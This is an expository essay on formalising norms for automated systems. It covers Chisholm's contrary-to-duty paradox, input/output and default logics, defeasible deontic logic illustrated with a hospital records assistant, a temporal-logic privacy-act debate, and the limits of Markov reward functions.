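2. What is obligatory in a context depends only on the possibilities in that context. Among A and B, "A" and "A or C" pick out the same grade. Among C and D, "C" and "A or C" do. So in both contexts the grade ought to be A or C.
3. Whatever is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in the context that combines them. So given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
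4. An obligation survives when the context shrinks, as long as it can still be met. So given B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
5. A is no longer possible, so the grade ought to be C.

A student who can't get an A is therefore obliged to get a C, even though a B is available and better. Under a simple ranking of the grades, this conclusion doesn't follow, because step 4 fails when the best of B, C and D is B. Kjos-Hanssen also proves that in any finite model of the strongest 1997 version, at most one world is forbidden. Jones stays at home in two of our four worlds, so in that model it can't even be true that he ought to go.

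### Putting dates on duties

Another approach is to specify when each duty is in force. Suppose you promise a friend on Monday to help her on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday. On Monday you ought to keep the promise, so you ought not to be apologising on Saturday. If you haven't helped her by Friday evening, it is too late to keep the promise, and from then on you ought to apologise. You never have both duties at once. Logics that combine dates with conditional duties also avoid the pragmatic oddity, and they allow factual detachment once the condition is past or settled.

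This works well for apologies, which come after the breach, but less well for Jones, who has to phone before he leaves. At that moment he could still go, so he ought to go and ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. But we know he will stay at home, so if he phones, they will wait for him in vain. Adding dates to the formulas doesn't settle whether he should phone, because that depends on whether duties follow from what he can do or from what he will do.

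Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot described a version in 1996 in which time plays no part at all. A set of cottage regulations requires that:

1. There is no dog.
2. If there is no dog, there is no warning sign.
3. If there is a dog, there is a warning sign.

There is a dog, all the regulations apply at once, and the dog and the sign would be there at the same time. Deontic detachment gives us a duty to have no sign from the first two regulations. The dog's presence is now settled, so even restricted factual detachment gives us a duty to have a sign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that the formalized regulations are inconsistent in many logics with dated duties. A plain ranking avoids this problem because it doesn't let us detach any duty from the dog's presence.

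Hospitals have rules with the same structure. A hospital might ban patient records from portable drives, forbid red labels on drives without records, and require a red label on any drive that contains records despite the ban.

Other logicians attach duties to actions instead of states of affairs. But some contrary-to-duty rules don't seem to be about anyone's actions. For example, a car's doors ought to be closed, and if they aren't, a warning light ought to come on. Defenders of the action-based approach can reply that the warning system is the agent, though it is odd to say that a warning system has duties.

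### Norms as rules that take in facts

Input/output logic gives up the idea that a norm is a statement about worlds. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, designed it for norms that are neither true nor false. A norm is a pair consisting of a condition and a duty. The logic takes in the facts, finds the norms whose conditions they meet, and puts out the corresponding duties. Jones has three norms:

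- (always, g)
- (g, t)
- (¬g, ¬t)

Suppose the input is the fact ¬g. The simplest versions of the logic output g and ¬t, which is already awkward, since g requires Jones to go when we have just stated that he doesn't. Some versions also let outputs trigger further norms, which corresponds to deontic detachment. In those versions, g triggers the middle norm, so the output contains both t and ¬t.

*Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2001) fixes this by keeping as many norms as possible without producing an output that conflicts with the input. Given ¬g, the logic drops the norm (always, g), which would output g. It keeps the other two, which together output only ¬t. So Jones ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, which is what he needs to know. The logic also gives a sensible result for the cottage owner, setting aside the ban on dogs and outputting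 a duty to have a sign. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) similarly accepts a derived duty only if it is consistent with the facts.

The output no longer includes the duty that Jones has broken. The norm is still in the rulebook, so a monitor can compare it with what Jones did, but this has to be done as a separate step.

The result also depends on how the programmer divides the rulebook into norms. Suppose the hospital enters "keep records confidential and accurate" as a single norm. After a leak, this norm conflicts with the facts, and the logic sets aside all of it, including the duty to keep records accurate. If the hospital enters two norms instead, the duty to keep records accurate stays in force. As with "close the window and play the piano", someone who knows the rule's purpose has to decide whether its parts can be separated.

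When duties conflict, there may be several ways to keep as many norms as possible. If I have promised to meet Jones and promised not to, I can keep either norm but not both. The user then has to choose whether to accept only the duties that follow from every such way of keeping the norms, or all those that follow from at least one.

### Logic programs and lighter logics

Much recent work focuses less on finding the right theory of "ought" than on getting a computer to give the right answers. One popular tool is answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them.

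In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) turn each duty into a constraint that rules out any world where the duty isn't met. If Jones doesn't go, the program drops the constraint that he must. That leaves two acceptable worlds, one in which he goes and tells them and one in which he does neither. Adding the fact that he doesn't go leaves only the second. In the cottage example, the same method produces a world where the cottage has a dog and a warning sign. Gupta and colleagues also translate O(p → q) and p → Oq into the same constraint, so the programmer doesn't have to choose where to put O.

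They say this resolves the paradoxes "simply and elegantly", and the program certainly gives the right answer about the phone call. But it is much worse at representing that Jones did something wrong. Until we specify what he does, the program accepts both worlds and doesn't rank the one in which he helps his neighbours above the other. A planner that used it could choose to stay at home.

Gupta and colleagues treat a real exception in the same way. In their example, a ban on eating with your fingers is lifted when someone serves you asparagus. The program switches off a duty in both cases, even though only Jones has broken a rule. A hospital has to distinguish a permitted emergency disclosure from a leak, which is a violation.

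Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, warn against encoding a rule that limits the damage of a violation as a permission. They discuss regulations under which a cottage must not have a fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. Shortening the first two rules to "there may be a fence if it is white" would wrongly permit white fences, which are better than green ones but still shouldn't be there. Hatschka and colleagues therefore use weak constraints, which a solver may violate by incurring a penalty. An inland fence incurs a penalty whatever its colour, while a fence by the sea incurs none.

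Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, build penalties into a decision procedure for autonomous systems. Their Lightweight Deontic Logic allows duties only about basic statements, so "mail the letter or burn it" can't be written as a duty and Ross's paradox can't arise. The logic has factual detachment but not deontic detachment, and it tolerates conflicting duties. In the worst case, checking whether a set of its formulas is consistent is no harder than in ordinary propositional logic.

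The designer gives each norm a weight, and the system chooses the action with the lowest total weight of violations. Suppose going has weight 3, telling them if he goes has weight 1, and keeping quiet if he stays at home has weight 1. The options then cost:

- 0 for going and telling them
- 1 for going unannounced
- 3 for staying at home silently
- 4 for staying at home after saying he'd come

These weights reproduce our earlier ranking. They also make up for the missing deontic detachment, since going and telling them has the lowest penalty. With any positive weights, breaking the original duty and then the backup duty has a higher penalty than breaking only the original one.

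But the weights do affect other choices. If going has weight 1 and telling them has weight 2, staying at home silently carries a smaller penalty than going unannounced, so Jones, whose phone is dead, stays at home. Engesser and Ciabattoni accept that when several norms interact, someone has to choose weights that reflect the right priorities. Because the weights are added up, enough small violations can also outweigh a serious one. A hospital that wants some bans to hold whatever other norms are violated would have to give them very high weights or treat them separately.

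### Whether the puzzle is solved

The LogiKEy project makes it easier to test the many available logics on the same cases. It defines each one inside higher-order logic, a very expressive language that existing proof assistants support. A statement about Jones becomes a function that gives a truth value for each world. "It ought to be that p" means that p is true in every world that is ideal from the standpoint of the current one. To switch to a ranked logic, the user replaces that definition with one that refers to a ranking. The same proof assistants can then search for proofs and counterexamples in the new logic, so nobody has to write a new prover.

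*Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) embeds a logic by Carmo and Jones in higher-order logic (HOL). *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) does the same for a ranked logic by Lennart Åqvist and tests it on puzzles about broken duties. According to the 2019 paper, nobody needs a theorem prover to see that Åqvist's logic can handle these puzzles and the standard system can't. The tools matter for larger applications, whose usefulness nobody can establish with pen and paper. Benzmüller and colleagues say that Chisholm's pattern also occurs in law, including the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR).

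Tests like these can show that a logic gets a given case wrong, but somebody has to think of the case. Carmo and Jones listed nine requirements for an adequate solution, including that the formalizations be consistent and non-redundant, work for timeless cases, record violations, and avoid the pragmatic oddity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the version of their logic published in 2002 meets all nine. Its 2022 successor still gets the exam puzzle wrong. Kjos-Hanssen found the puzzle by studying the output of a computer script. The proof assistant Lean has confirmed that the axioms make a C obligatory, but a person had to recognize that this is absurd.

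Chisholm's puzzle is solved in the sense that programmers have several ways to encode his four sentences and get sensible answers. But no single logic gives sensible answers for every set of rules and every purpose, and there is some reason to doubt that one ever will. The legal theorist Jaap Hage, whom Kjos-Hanssen quotes, argued in 2000 that people expect deontic logic both to describe what would ideally be the case and to specify what someone should do in the world as it is. He thought these were hard to reconcile in one logic, unless it handled them in separate parts.

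A separate monitor and planner would suit the hospital. After a leak, the monitor has to keep applying the ban on disclosure so that it can record the breach, while the planner has to account for the assistant's new duty to tell the patient. Both can work from the same three rules without a general theory of "ought", but someone at the hospital has to specify which failures are worse than others, when a breach can no longer be prevented, and whether a given disclosure was a breach or a permitted exception.

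## Permissions and rules with exceptions

A program has to represent a permission to tell a breach from a permitted exception. Standard deontic logic can't represent the hospital's emergency rule as an exception, because it takes "the assistant may disclose" to mean that the assistant has no duty not to disclose. That contradicts the ban on disclosure without consent.

### Weak and strong permission

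The assistant may tell callers the visiting hours because no rule forbids it, which logicians call weak permission. It may disclose a record in an emergency because a rule expressly allows it, which is strong permission. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) argue in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* that deontic logic needs both. Some permissions exist only because nobody has issued a prohibition. Others make sense only as exceptions to a prohibition, such as the permission for authorised personnel to enter implied by a sign reading "No admittance. Authorised personnel only".

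Weak and strong permissions behave differently when the rules change. If the hospital tells the assistant to stop answering general enquiries, the weak permission to give visiting hours disappears. If the hospital bans sending files outside the building, the emergency permission stays in the rulebook and is a reason not to apply the new ban to an ambulance crew. Some logicians extend this protection to whatever a strong permission depends on. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* explains that an act has "dynamic" permission if forbidding it would block something the rules expressly permit. For example, if a doctor may read records in an emergency, the hospital can't coherently forbid the doctor to log in.

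A machine needs both weak and strong permissions because a rulebook may omit an act either because it is harmless or because nobody thought of it. An assistant that acted only when a rule explicitly allowed it (strong permission) would need a rule for every trivial reply. One that did anything no rule prohibited (weak permission) might sell appointment statistics to an insurer if no rule mentioned that. A designer can accept weak permission for harmless acts and require strong permission for risky ones, but only if the logic distinguishes the two.

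### Tea or coffee

A host who says "you may have tea or coffee" normally lets the guest choose either. Von Wright remarked that people understand "you may work or relax" the same way. Standard deontic logic doesn't support the inference from "tea or coffee is permitted" to "tea is permitted and coffee is permitted". If the guest has tea in some ideal world and coffee in none, "tea or coffee" is permitted although coffee is forbidden.

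The obvious repair is to add a free choice principle, P(t or c) → (Pt and Pc). Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show how quickly this goes wrong. Let s stand for any act at all, such as stealing the spoons:

1. Pt. You may have tea.
2. t → (t or s). This is a theorem of ordinary logic.
3. P(t or s), by inheritance, which works for permissions as it does for duties.
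4. Ps, by the free choice principle. You may steal the spoons.

Therefore, if one thing is permitted, everything is. The same follows if one thing is obligatory, since by axiom D whatever is obligatory is also permitted. And if everything is permitted, nothing is obligatory, because neglecting any duty is permitted.

Many linguists prefer a pragmatic explanation, which leaves the logic unchanged. On this view, the guest infers the choice because the host mentioned both drinks, and a host who meant to allow only tea would have said "tea". The host can cancel the inference by adding "but I forget which". Negation also supports this view, because "you may not have tea or coffee" rules out both drinks. If "you may have tea or coffee" literally meant that each was permitted, its negation would mean only that at least one was not permitted. On the pragmatic view, free choice is handled when a sentence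 is translated into logic, so someone who formalizes "the assistant may send the record by courier or encrypted email" should write two permissions if the author meant to offer a choice.

Semantic answers build the choice into the meaning of the words. "Or" might introduce a list of options that are all open, so that "tea" no longer implies "tea or stealing the spoons" and line 2 fails. Alternatively, "permitted" might mean that every way of doing the act is acceptable. Line 3 then fails, because one way of having tea or stealing the spoons is to steal the spoons, which is not acceptable. But this meaning permits too much, since permission to have tea now covers having tea while stealing the spoons. Dropping inheritance doesn't help, because "tea" is logically equivalent to "tea with theft, or tea without theft", and the free choice principle permits each of them.

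Governatori and Rotolo drop inheritance for strong permissions and restrict the free choice principle. They give the example of a dinner where etiquette allows guests to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. Unrestricted free choice would make talking both permitted and forbidden for a guest who is eating. They therefore use two guarded principles:

- If there is a strong permission to do p or q, and p is forbidden, then there is a strong permission to do q.
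- If there is a strong permission to do p or q, and neither is forbidden, then there is a strong permission to do each.

If "permitted" just meant "not forbidden", the last principle would be circular. It adds something only when strong permission is separate from the absence of a prohibition. This can matter because permissions trigger further duties. In another of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, a customer whose clothes don't fit may exchange them or keep them and get a small refund. Anyone who is permitted to exchange and does so must return the original packaging. A program that can't derive the permission to exchange will never derive the duty to return the packaging.

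### Conclusions that new facts remove

In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If some premises imply that the assistant must not disclose something, then the same premises plus "there is an emergency" still imply it. This property, called monotonicity, suits mathematics, where a theorem stays proved whatever else we learn. Reasoning with rules that have exceptions is not monotonic. In Plato's *Republic*, a person should return what they borrowed, unless it is a weapon and the lender has since gone mad. Before we learn that the lender has gone mad, it is reasonable to conclude that the weapon should be returned, and afterward it no longer is.

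A programmer can stay within ordinary logic by writing the exception into the ban, so that disclosure is forbidden if there is no consent and no emergency. But the program then has to prove that there is no emergency before it can apply the ban. Each further exception adds another condition to prove, and the list of possible exceptions may be endless.

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, lets a program assume the normal case. It underlies Catala, a programming language for statutes. A default has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. The program may draw the conclusion if it can prove the prerequisite and can't prove anything that contradicts the justification. In the hospital's default, the prerequisite is a request without consent, the justification is that there is no emergency, and the conclusion is that the assistant must not disclose. The program can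 reach that conclusion without proving that there is no emergency.

Defaults can conflict. Suppose adults are normally competent to give consent, and heavily sedated patients normally aren't. For a heavily sedated adult, applying either default blocks the other. This gives two "extensions", sets of conclusions reached by applying as many defaults as possible without contradiction. A credulous reasoner accepts anything in at least one extension, and a sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in all of them.

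*A logic for default deontic reasoning*, from December 2025, uses the same format for facts, duties and permissions. In one example, Mary is an adult, adults are employed by default, and employed people ought to file a tax form. If we learn that she is a university student, the default no longer applies and neither does the duty. Each norm has its own list of constraints, whereas constrained input/output logic uses one list for all norms. Each line of a proof records the conditions and constraints it relies on, so a checker can test the proof locally. The main theorem is that a duty or permission has a proof exactly when it belongs to at least one extension. This is a credulous standard, so a proof that the assistant has one duty doesn't rule out a proof that it has an incompatible one.

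The 2025 logic handles an exception by amending the rule it limits. For example, you ought not to kill a dog, but you ought to kill one that is gravely attacking a child. For the specific rule to override the general one, the logician has to add the attack to the general rule's constraints, because only new facts, not new rules, can remove a conclusion in this logic. A hospital that adds an exception to a ban therefore has to edit the ban as well. The paper leaves a ranking of norms to future work.

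### Facts, rules and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic already has such a ranking. The rules stay as their authors wrote them, and a separate list states which rule beats which. A complete theory has five parts:

| Part | What it does | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Describe the case | A caller has asked for a record |
| Strict rules | Hold without exception | Emailing a record counts as disclosing it |
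| Defeasible rules | Support a conclusion unless something defeats it | Normally, the assistant must not disclose a record on request |
| Defeaters | Block a conclusion without supporting one | A power cut suspends the duty to reply within an hour |
| Priority relation | Says which of two conflicting rules wins | The emergency permission beats the ban |

Strict rules often connect specific acts to general concepts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A program can recognize the permission as an exception to the ban only if it has a rule that turning right counts as proceeding. Governatori and colleagues leave out strict rules for simplicity but give exact conditions for proving duties and permissions.

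The hospital's three rules become four, because consent and emergencies are separate exceptions:

| Name | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Someone requests the record | The assistant must not disclose it |
| Consent | Someone requests the record, and the patient consents | The assistant may disclose it |
| Emergency | Someone requests the record, and there is an emergency | The assistant may disclose it |
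| Tell | The assistant must not disclose the record, and has disclosed it | The assistant must tell the patient |

The priority relation says that Consent beats Ban and that Emergency beats Ban.

A rule applies if the facts include all its factual conditions and the program has already proved any conditions about duties or permissions. The program discards a rule if one of its factual conditions is missing or if it has refuted one of the others. Unless the facts already state that q is obligatory, the program proves it in three steps:

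1. Check that the facts don't deny the duty, and don't state that the opposite of q is obligatory or permitted.
2. Find a rule that applies and makes q obligatory.
3. Examine every rule for the opposite of q, including permissions and defeaters. The program must have discarded each of them, or found a stronger rule for q that applies. Only an obligation can beat a permission or a defeater in this way.

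Proving a permission works similarly, except that the program needs a permissive rule in step 2 and only has to overcome opposing obligations in step 3. Permissions don't conflict with each other, so an act and its omission can both be permitted.

The program can also refute a duty by showing that the steps for proving it must fail. Disclosure is weakly permitted if the program refutes the duty not to disclose, and strongly permitted if it proves the permission to disclose. Conclusions that rest only on facts and strict rules are called "definite". New facts can overturn all other conclusions, which are called "defeasible".

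### The hospital's three cases

**There is no emergency.** The only other fact is that a caller has requested the record. Ban applies. The program discards Consent and Emergency because neither consent nor an emergency is among the facts. No other rule conflicts with Ban, so disclosure is forbidden. If the assistant discloses anyway, we add that fact, Tell applies, and the assistant must tell the patient. Unlike constrained input/output logic, this logic keeps the broken duty among its conclusions, so a monitor can record the breach.

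**There is an emergency.** Ban and Emergency both apply, and Emergency is stronger, so the program proves that the assistant may disclose and refutes the duty not to disclose. Tell's condition includes that duty, so the program discards Tell, and the assistant doesn't have to confess to a breach, because there was none. Adding the emergency as a fact has removed a conclusion without causing a contradiction.

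**Nobody knows whether there is an emergency.** The program's only fact is the request. It finds no "emergency" among its facts, so it discards the Emergency rule, as it did when there was no emergency, and concludes that disclosure is forbidden. The woman whose brother has collapsed abroad can't get the list of his medicines until someone records an emergency.

How the hospital writes the exception also matters. If Emergency were a defeater, it would block Ban, but the program couldn't use it to prove a permission that other rules could mention. Making Emergency an obligation would be worse, because the assistant would have to disclose a record to anyone who asked during an emergency. Governatori and colleagues consider a similar case, a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that doesn't apply where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If a programmer represents the sign as a stronger obligation,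 drivers who see it must make a U-turn.

### What a missing fact means

The program treats any factual condition it can't find as unmet, including negative conditions. This is slightly different from how programmers often describe this treatment of unknowns, which is that the program assumes whatever it can't prove is false. Suppose the programmer moves the exception into the ban, so that disclosure is forbidden if someone requests the record and there is no emergency. If nobody knows whether there is an emergency, "there is no emergency" is missing from the facts. The program then discards the ban, so disclosure is weakly permitted and the caller gets the record. The two versions sound equivalent in English, but only the one with a separate exception protects the patient's privacy when the facts are unknown.

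Someone therefore has to decide, for each condition, who should bear the risk of a missing fact. Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, treat failing to do what one normally ought to do as a violation unless a more specific duty overrides the general one. They want to give criminals as few opportunities as possible to plead exceptional circumstances. This strict presumption seems right for burglary, but a hospital might prefer a different one about medicines for an unconscious man, or have the assistant ask a nurse.

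Missing facts can also create duties. Governatori and colleagues have a shorthand for backup duties. It could combine Ban and Tell as "don't disclose, and failing that, tell the patient". Under their definitions, the backup duty applies unless the facts state that the assistant fulfilled the original one. If the log records disclosures but not refusals, the program will derive a duty to tell patients about disclosures that never took place.

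### How fast a program can answer

Governatori and colleagues' algorithm computes all the conclusions of a theory in their logic in time proportional to the theory's size. It repeatedly deletes conditions it has established and rules that can no longer apply, until nothing changes. In 2012 they knew of no other system with comparable abilities that was as fast.

The speed comes partly from a restricted language. Rules are about single acts and their negations, so a programmer can't write a duty to send the record "by courier or email" as one conclusion. The result also concerns rules about particular cases, so a program covering all of a hospital's patients needs a copy of each rule for every patient, although a decision about one request needs only that patient's copies.

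More expressive systems are slower. Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that deciding whether a conclusion belongs to at least one extension of a default theory is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists believe these problems are harder than satisfiability, the standard example of a problem with no known fast solution. Van der Torre and Tan's logic requires checking a conclusion against every order in which the premises could have arrived, and ten premises have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

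### Who sets the priorities

Lawyers have three traditional principles for deciding which of two conflicting rules wins. A specific rule beats a general one, a later rule beats an earlier one, and a rule from a higher authority beats one from a lower authority. A program can sometimes apply the first principle without help, by checking whether one rule's conditions include all of another's. In van der Torre and Tan's example, there should normally be no fence around a cottage, but a cottage next to a cliff should have a white one. The cliff rule wins because it is more specific. For the other two principles, someone has to enter each rule's date and source.

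Even preferring the more specific rule often fails to resolve a conflict. Suppose a hospital forbids disclosing children's records without a guardian's consent but permits disclosure in emergencies. When a child arrives alone by ambulance, both rules apply and neither is more specific.

The principles can also clash. Suppose the hospital wrote its emergency permission in 2020, and a national regulator issues a general ban on disclosure without consent in 2026. The permission is more specific, but the ban is later and comes from a higher authority. Lawyers have a maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one, and they usually put authority above both date and specificity. But whether the regulator meant to abolish emergency disclosure is a question of interpretation, and the priority relation only records somebody's answer. In an emergency without consent, the four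 possible entries have these effects:

| Priority entered | Can the program prove the ban? | Can it prove the permission? |
|---|---|---|
| The permission beats the ban | No | Yes |
| The ban beats the permission | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |
| Each beats the other | Yes | Yes |

Leaving out the priority between conflicting rules is risky. Governatori and colleagues discuss a park with a ban on vehicles and a duty to enter in an emergency. If neither rule is stronger, the program proves neither the ban nor the duty, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. Logicians call this sceptical reasoning, but it doesn't always protect patients. Without a priority, an assistant that does whatever isn't forbidden will disclose the record, while one that needs strong permission will refuse.

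A programmer who mechanically applies two conflicting principles gets the result in the last row, where disclosure is both forbidden and permitted. Governatori and colleagues prove that their logic never makes an act both obligatory and forbidden, or both forbidden and permitted, if the facts are consistent and the priorities contain no cycles. Software can easily find a cycle, but a person has to decide which priority to delete.

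Ranking permissions requires interpretation too. The US Copyright Act lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages instead of actual damages and profits. Governatori and colleagues formalize this as an ordered list of permissions with actual damages at the top, an order they infer from the word "instead". But under their definitions, a program can prove a lower permission only after refuting the ones above it. It therefore can't prove that an owner entitled to actual damages may choose statutory damages, even though the Act allows this.

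Finally, whoever writes the rules has to decide whether an overridden rule still has any force. Van der Torre and Tan distinguish a duty that an exception cancels from one that something more important outweighs. An exception cancels the ban on fences for a cottage next to a cliff, so its owner has no duty to avoid them. Someone who prevents a disaster by breaking a promise still had a duty to keep it, and may owe an apology. In the hospital's program, an emergency cancels the ban completely, so a patient who was unconscious at the time might never learn that a foreign clinic has the record. If the hospital wants patients to be told, it has to add a fifth rule.

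## What temporal logic and reward functions can express

Defeasible logic handles one request at a time, but an assistant that works for months also has to get the order and timing of its actions right. Engineers usually specify order and timing in temporal logic to check a system, and with a reward function to train one. Researchers have proved that both have limits, though at least one well-known supposed limit turned out to be the result of a bad translation.

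### Three norms in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, the language of the hospital's first formulas, treats each run as infinite and adds operators about the future to "and", "or" and "not". "Next p" is true in a state if p holds in the following one. "p until q" is true if q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state until then. "Eventually p" means that p holds now or in some later state, and "always p" means that p holds now and in every later state. "p unless q", which logicians call weak until, is like "p until q" except that q may never hold, in which case p must hold forever.

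This is enough for many everyday norms:

| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| The assistant must never delete its log | always ( not delete ) |
| It must answer every request | always ( request → eventually answer ) |
| It must not open a record before a nurse has confirmed who is asking | ( not open ) unless confirm |

The third formula does not limit what the assistant opens after the first confirmation, so a programmer who wants one confirmation per request has to write a longer formula.

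Temporal logic formulas have no operator for "ought", so their users have to agree to treat any run that makes a formula false as a breach. This convention works well for simple bans and duties. Permissions and rules about making amends for a breach are harder to express this way.

### A privacy act that goes wrong

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, invented a short privacy act to show why temporal logic might not suit real norms. He modelled it on Australian privacy law:

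1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Suppose a company with no court order collects both kinds on the same day, then destroys the personal information unread. The second section excuses the company for collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so the ban on collecting medical information applied all along, and the company broke it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

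To translate the act, he needed temporal versions of "forbidden" and "permitted". A ban applies at every moment, so "forbidden" became "always not". Standard deontic logic treats permission as the absence of a ban, so "permitted" became "not always not", which is equivalent to "eventually".

His first attempt produced contradictions whenever there was a court order, because the ban and its exception both applied. He therefore wrote the exceptions into the conditions of the bans. He also introduced an operator for compensation. "p, compensated by q" is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some point and q holds then or later. With "personal" and "medical" for the two kinds of collection, and "destroy" for destroying the personal information unread, the final version was:

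1. not order → ( not personal, compensated by destroy )
2. order → eventually personal
3. always not personal → always not medical
4. eventually personal → eventually medical

All four formulas are true of the company's run. The first holds because there is no order and the company destroys the personal information after collecting it. The second holds trivially. The third holds because its condition is false: the company did collect personal information. The fourth holds because the company collected both. A checker using these formulas would therefore pass the run, although every lawyer whom Governatori asked considered it illegal.

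A company can also violate the formulas without doing anything wrong. A company that obtains a court order and then decides not to use it violates the second formula, and one that lawfully collects personal information but no medical information violates the fourth.

### The reply

*Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* complains that people often cite Governatori's example as an argument against specifying norms in temporal logic at all. In it, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) answer that the example only discredits his translation. "The company may collect the data" and "the company will eventually collect the data" have completely different meanings, so nobody should expect one to stand in for the other. They drop the attempt to translate "permitted" and directly describe which runs comply:

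| Class of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | always ( order or ( not personal and not medical ) ) |
| Weakly compliant | eventually ( not order and personal ), and always ( not order and personal → eventually destroy ), and always ( not order → not medical ) |
| Violating | eventually ( not order and ( medical or ( personal and not eventually destroy ) ) ) |

Every run belongs to exactly one class. A run is violating if anyone collects medical information without an order, or if nobody makes amends for an illegal collection of personal information. Any other run is weakly compliant if it includes an illegal collection of personal information, and fully compliant if it doesn't. The company's run is violating because the company collected medical information without an order.

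Standard temporal logic can therefore separate legal runs from illegal ones under this act, and it can also distinguish runs with no violation from runs in which a violation was later repaired. The same method would fix the hospital's joint specification, so that a checker could distinguish an assistant that admits a leak from one that hides it.

Some of the vagueness in the original example carries over to the formulas. Alechina and colleagues note that "destroy" implicitly requires that nobody read the data before it is destroyed, which "not read until destroyed" would express better. They also point out that a real law would set a deadline. The formulas have another gap when a company illegally collects two files and later destroys only one, because a single "destroy" satisfies the formula for both.

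Governatori had already worked out which situations were compliant, weakly compliant and violating, and the reply turns his classification into formulas, so it doesn't show that temporal logic can do the legal reasoning. None of the formulas contains the word "permitted", although the third section of the act makes the ban on collecting medical information depend on permission. A person had to work out that, under this act, permission amounts to having a court order.

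This matters when the law changes. Suppose parliament also allows companies to collect personal information with written consent. The third section of the act then extends this permission to medical information automatically, but the formulas mention only court orders, so they are now wrong. A careful programmer could define "permitted" once and update the definition. But keeping that definition correct gets harder as exceptions and priorities accumulate, and defeasible logic was designed to handle them.

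Governatori had conceded that his example defeats only one formalization, but he thought the alternative was useless. He argued that if someone listed all the legal runs of a system and derived formulas from them, humans would have done all the reasoning, and checking the system against those formulas would always succeed. The point about human reasoning is fair. But the check can fail with the reply's formulas, because they come from a general classification and not from any particular system. A model checker could apply them to a business process that no lawyer has examined and find an illegal run that nobody expected.

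Researchers disagree about what permissions are for. Governatori wants a formal language to treat them as "first class citizens" alongside obligations, while *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) deliberately represents them only as exceptions to prohibitions. Exceptions are probably enough for a monitor that looks for breaches, but a system that has to explain why something was allowed, or apply rules that mention permission, needs a fuller representation of permissions.

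Governatori says the paradox is also easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic. He suspects that it affects any logic in which "permitted" means "true in at least one acceptable state", because a state with a compensated violation is also in some sense acceptable.

### Rewards and the robot that must not turn round

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. This is usually a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

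The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of such rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of finite sequences of steps. For each kind, they proved that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that captures it.

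One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Any direction will do, so there are four acceptable policies, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others. A smaller case, equivalent to the one in their proof, shows why. Suppose a robot patrols a ring-shaped corridor with two rooms. Whether it goes clockwise or anticlockwise, it reaches the other room. Let c₁ and a₁ be the rewards for leaving room 1 clockwise and anticlockwise, and c₂ and a₂ the rewards for leaving room 2. A robot that starts in room 1, and always gets x there and y in room 2, collects

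x + γy + γ²x + γ³y + … = (x + γy) / (1 − γ²)

The denominator is the same for every policy, so we can compare the numerators:

| Policy | x + γy |
|---|---|
| Always clockwise | c₁ + γc₂ |
| Always anticlockwise | a₁ + γa₂ |
| Clockwise from room 1, anticlockwise from room 2 | c₁ + γa₂ |
| Anticlockwise from room 1, clockwise from room 2 | a₁ + γc₂ |

The first two scores add up to c₁ + a₁ + γ(c₂ + a₂), and so do the last two. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the sum of their scores would be higher too, so no choice of rewards works. The norm is about how the robot's choice in room 2 relates to its choice in room 1, but the reward in room 2 can't depend on which way the robot left room 1.

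A designer who would accept a robot that always goes clockwise can reward going clockwise. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. A designer can also ban a single type of step by penalizing it. The theorem applies instead to norms that leave the agent a choice but require its choices to be consistent with each other.

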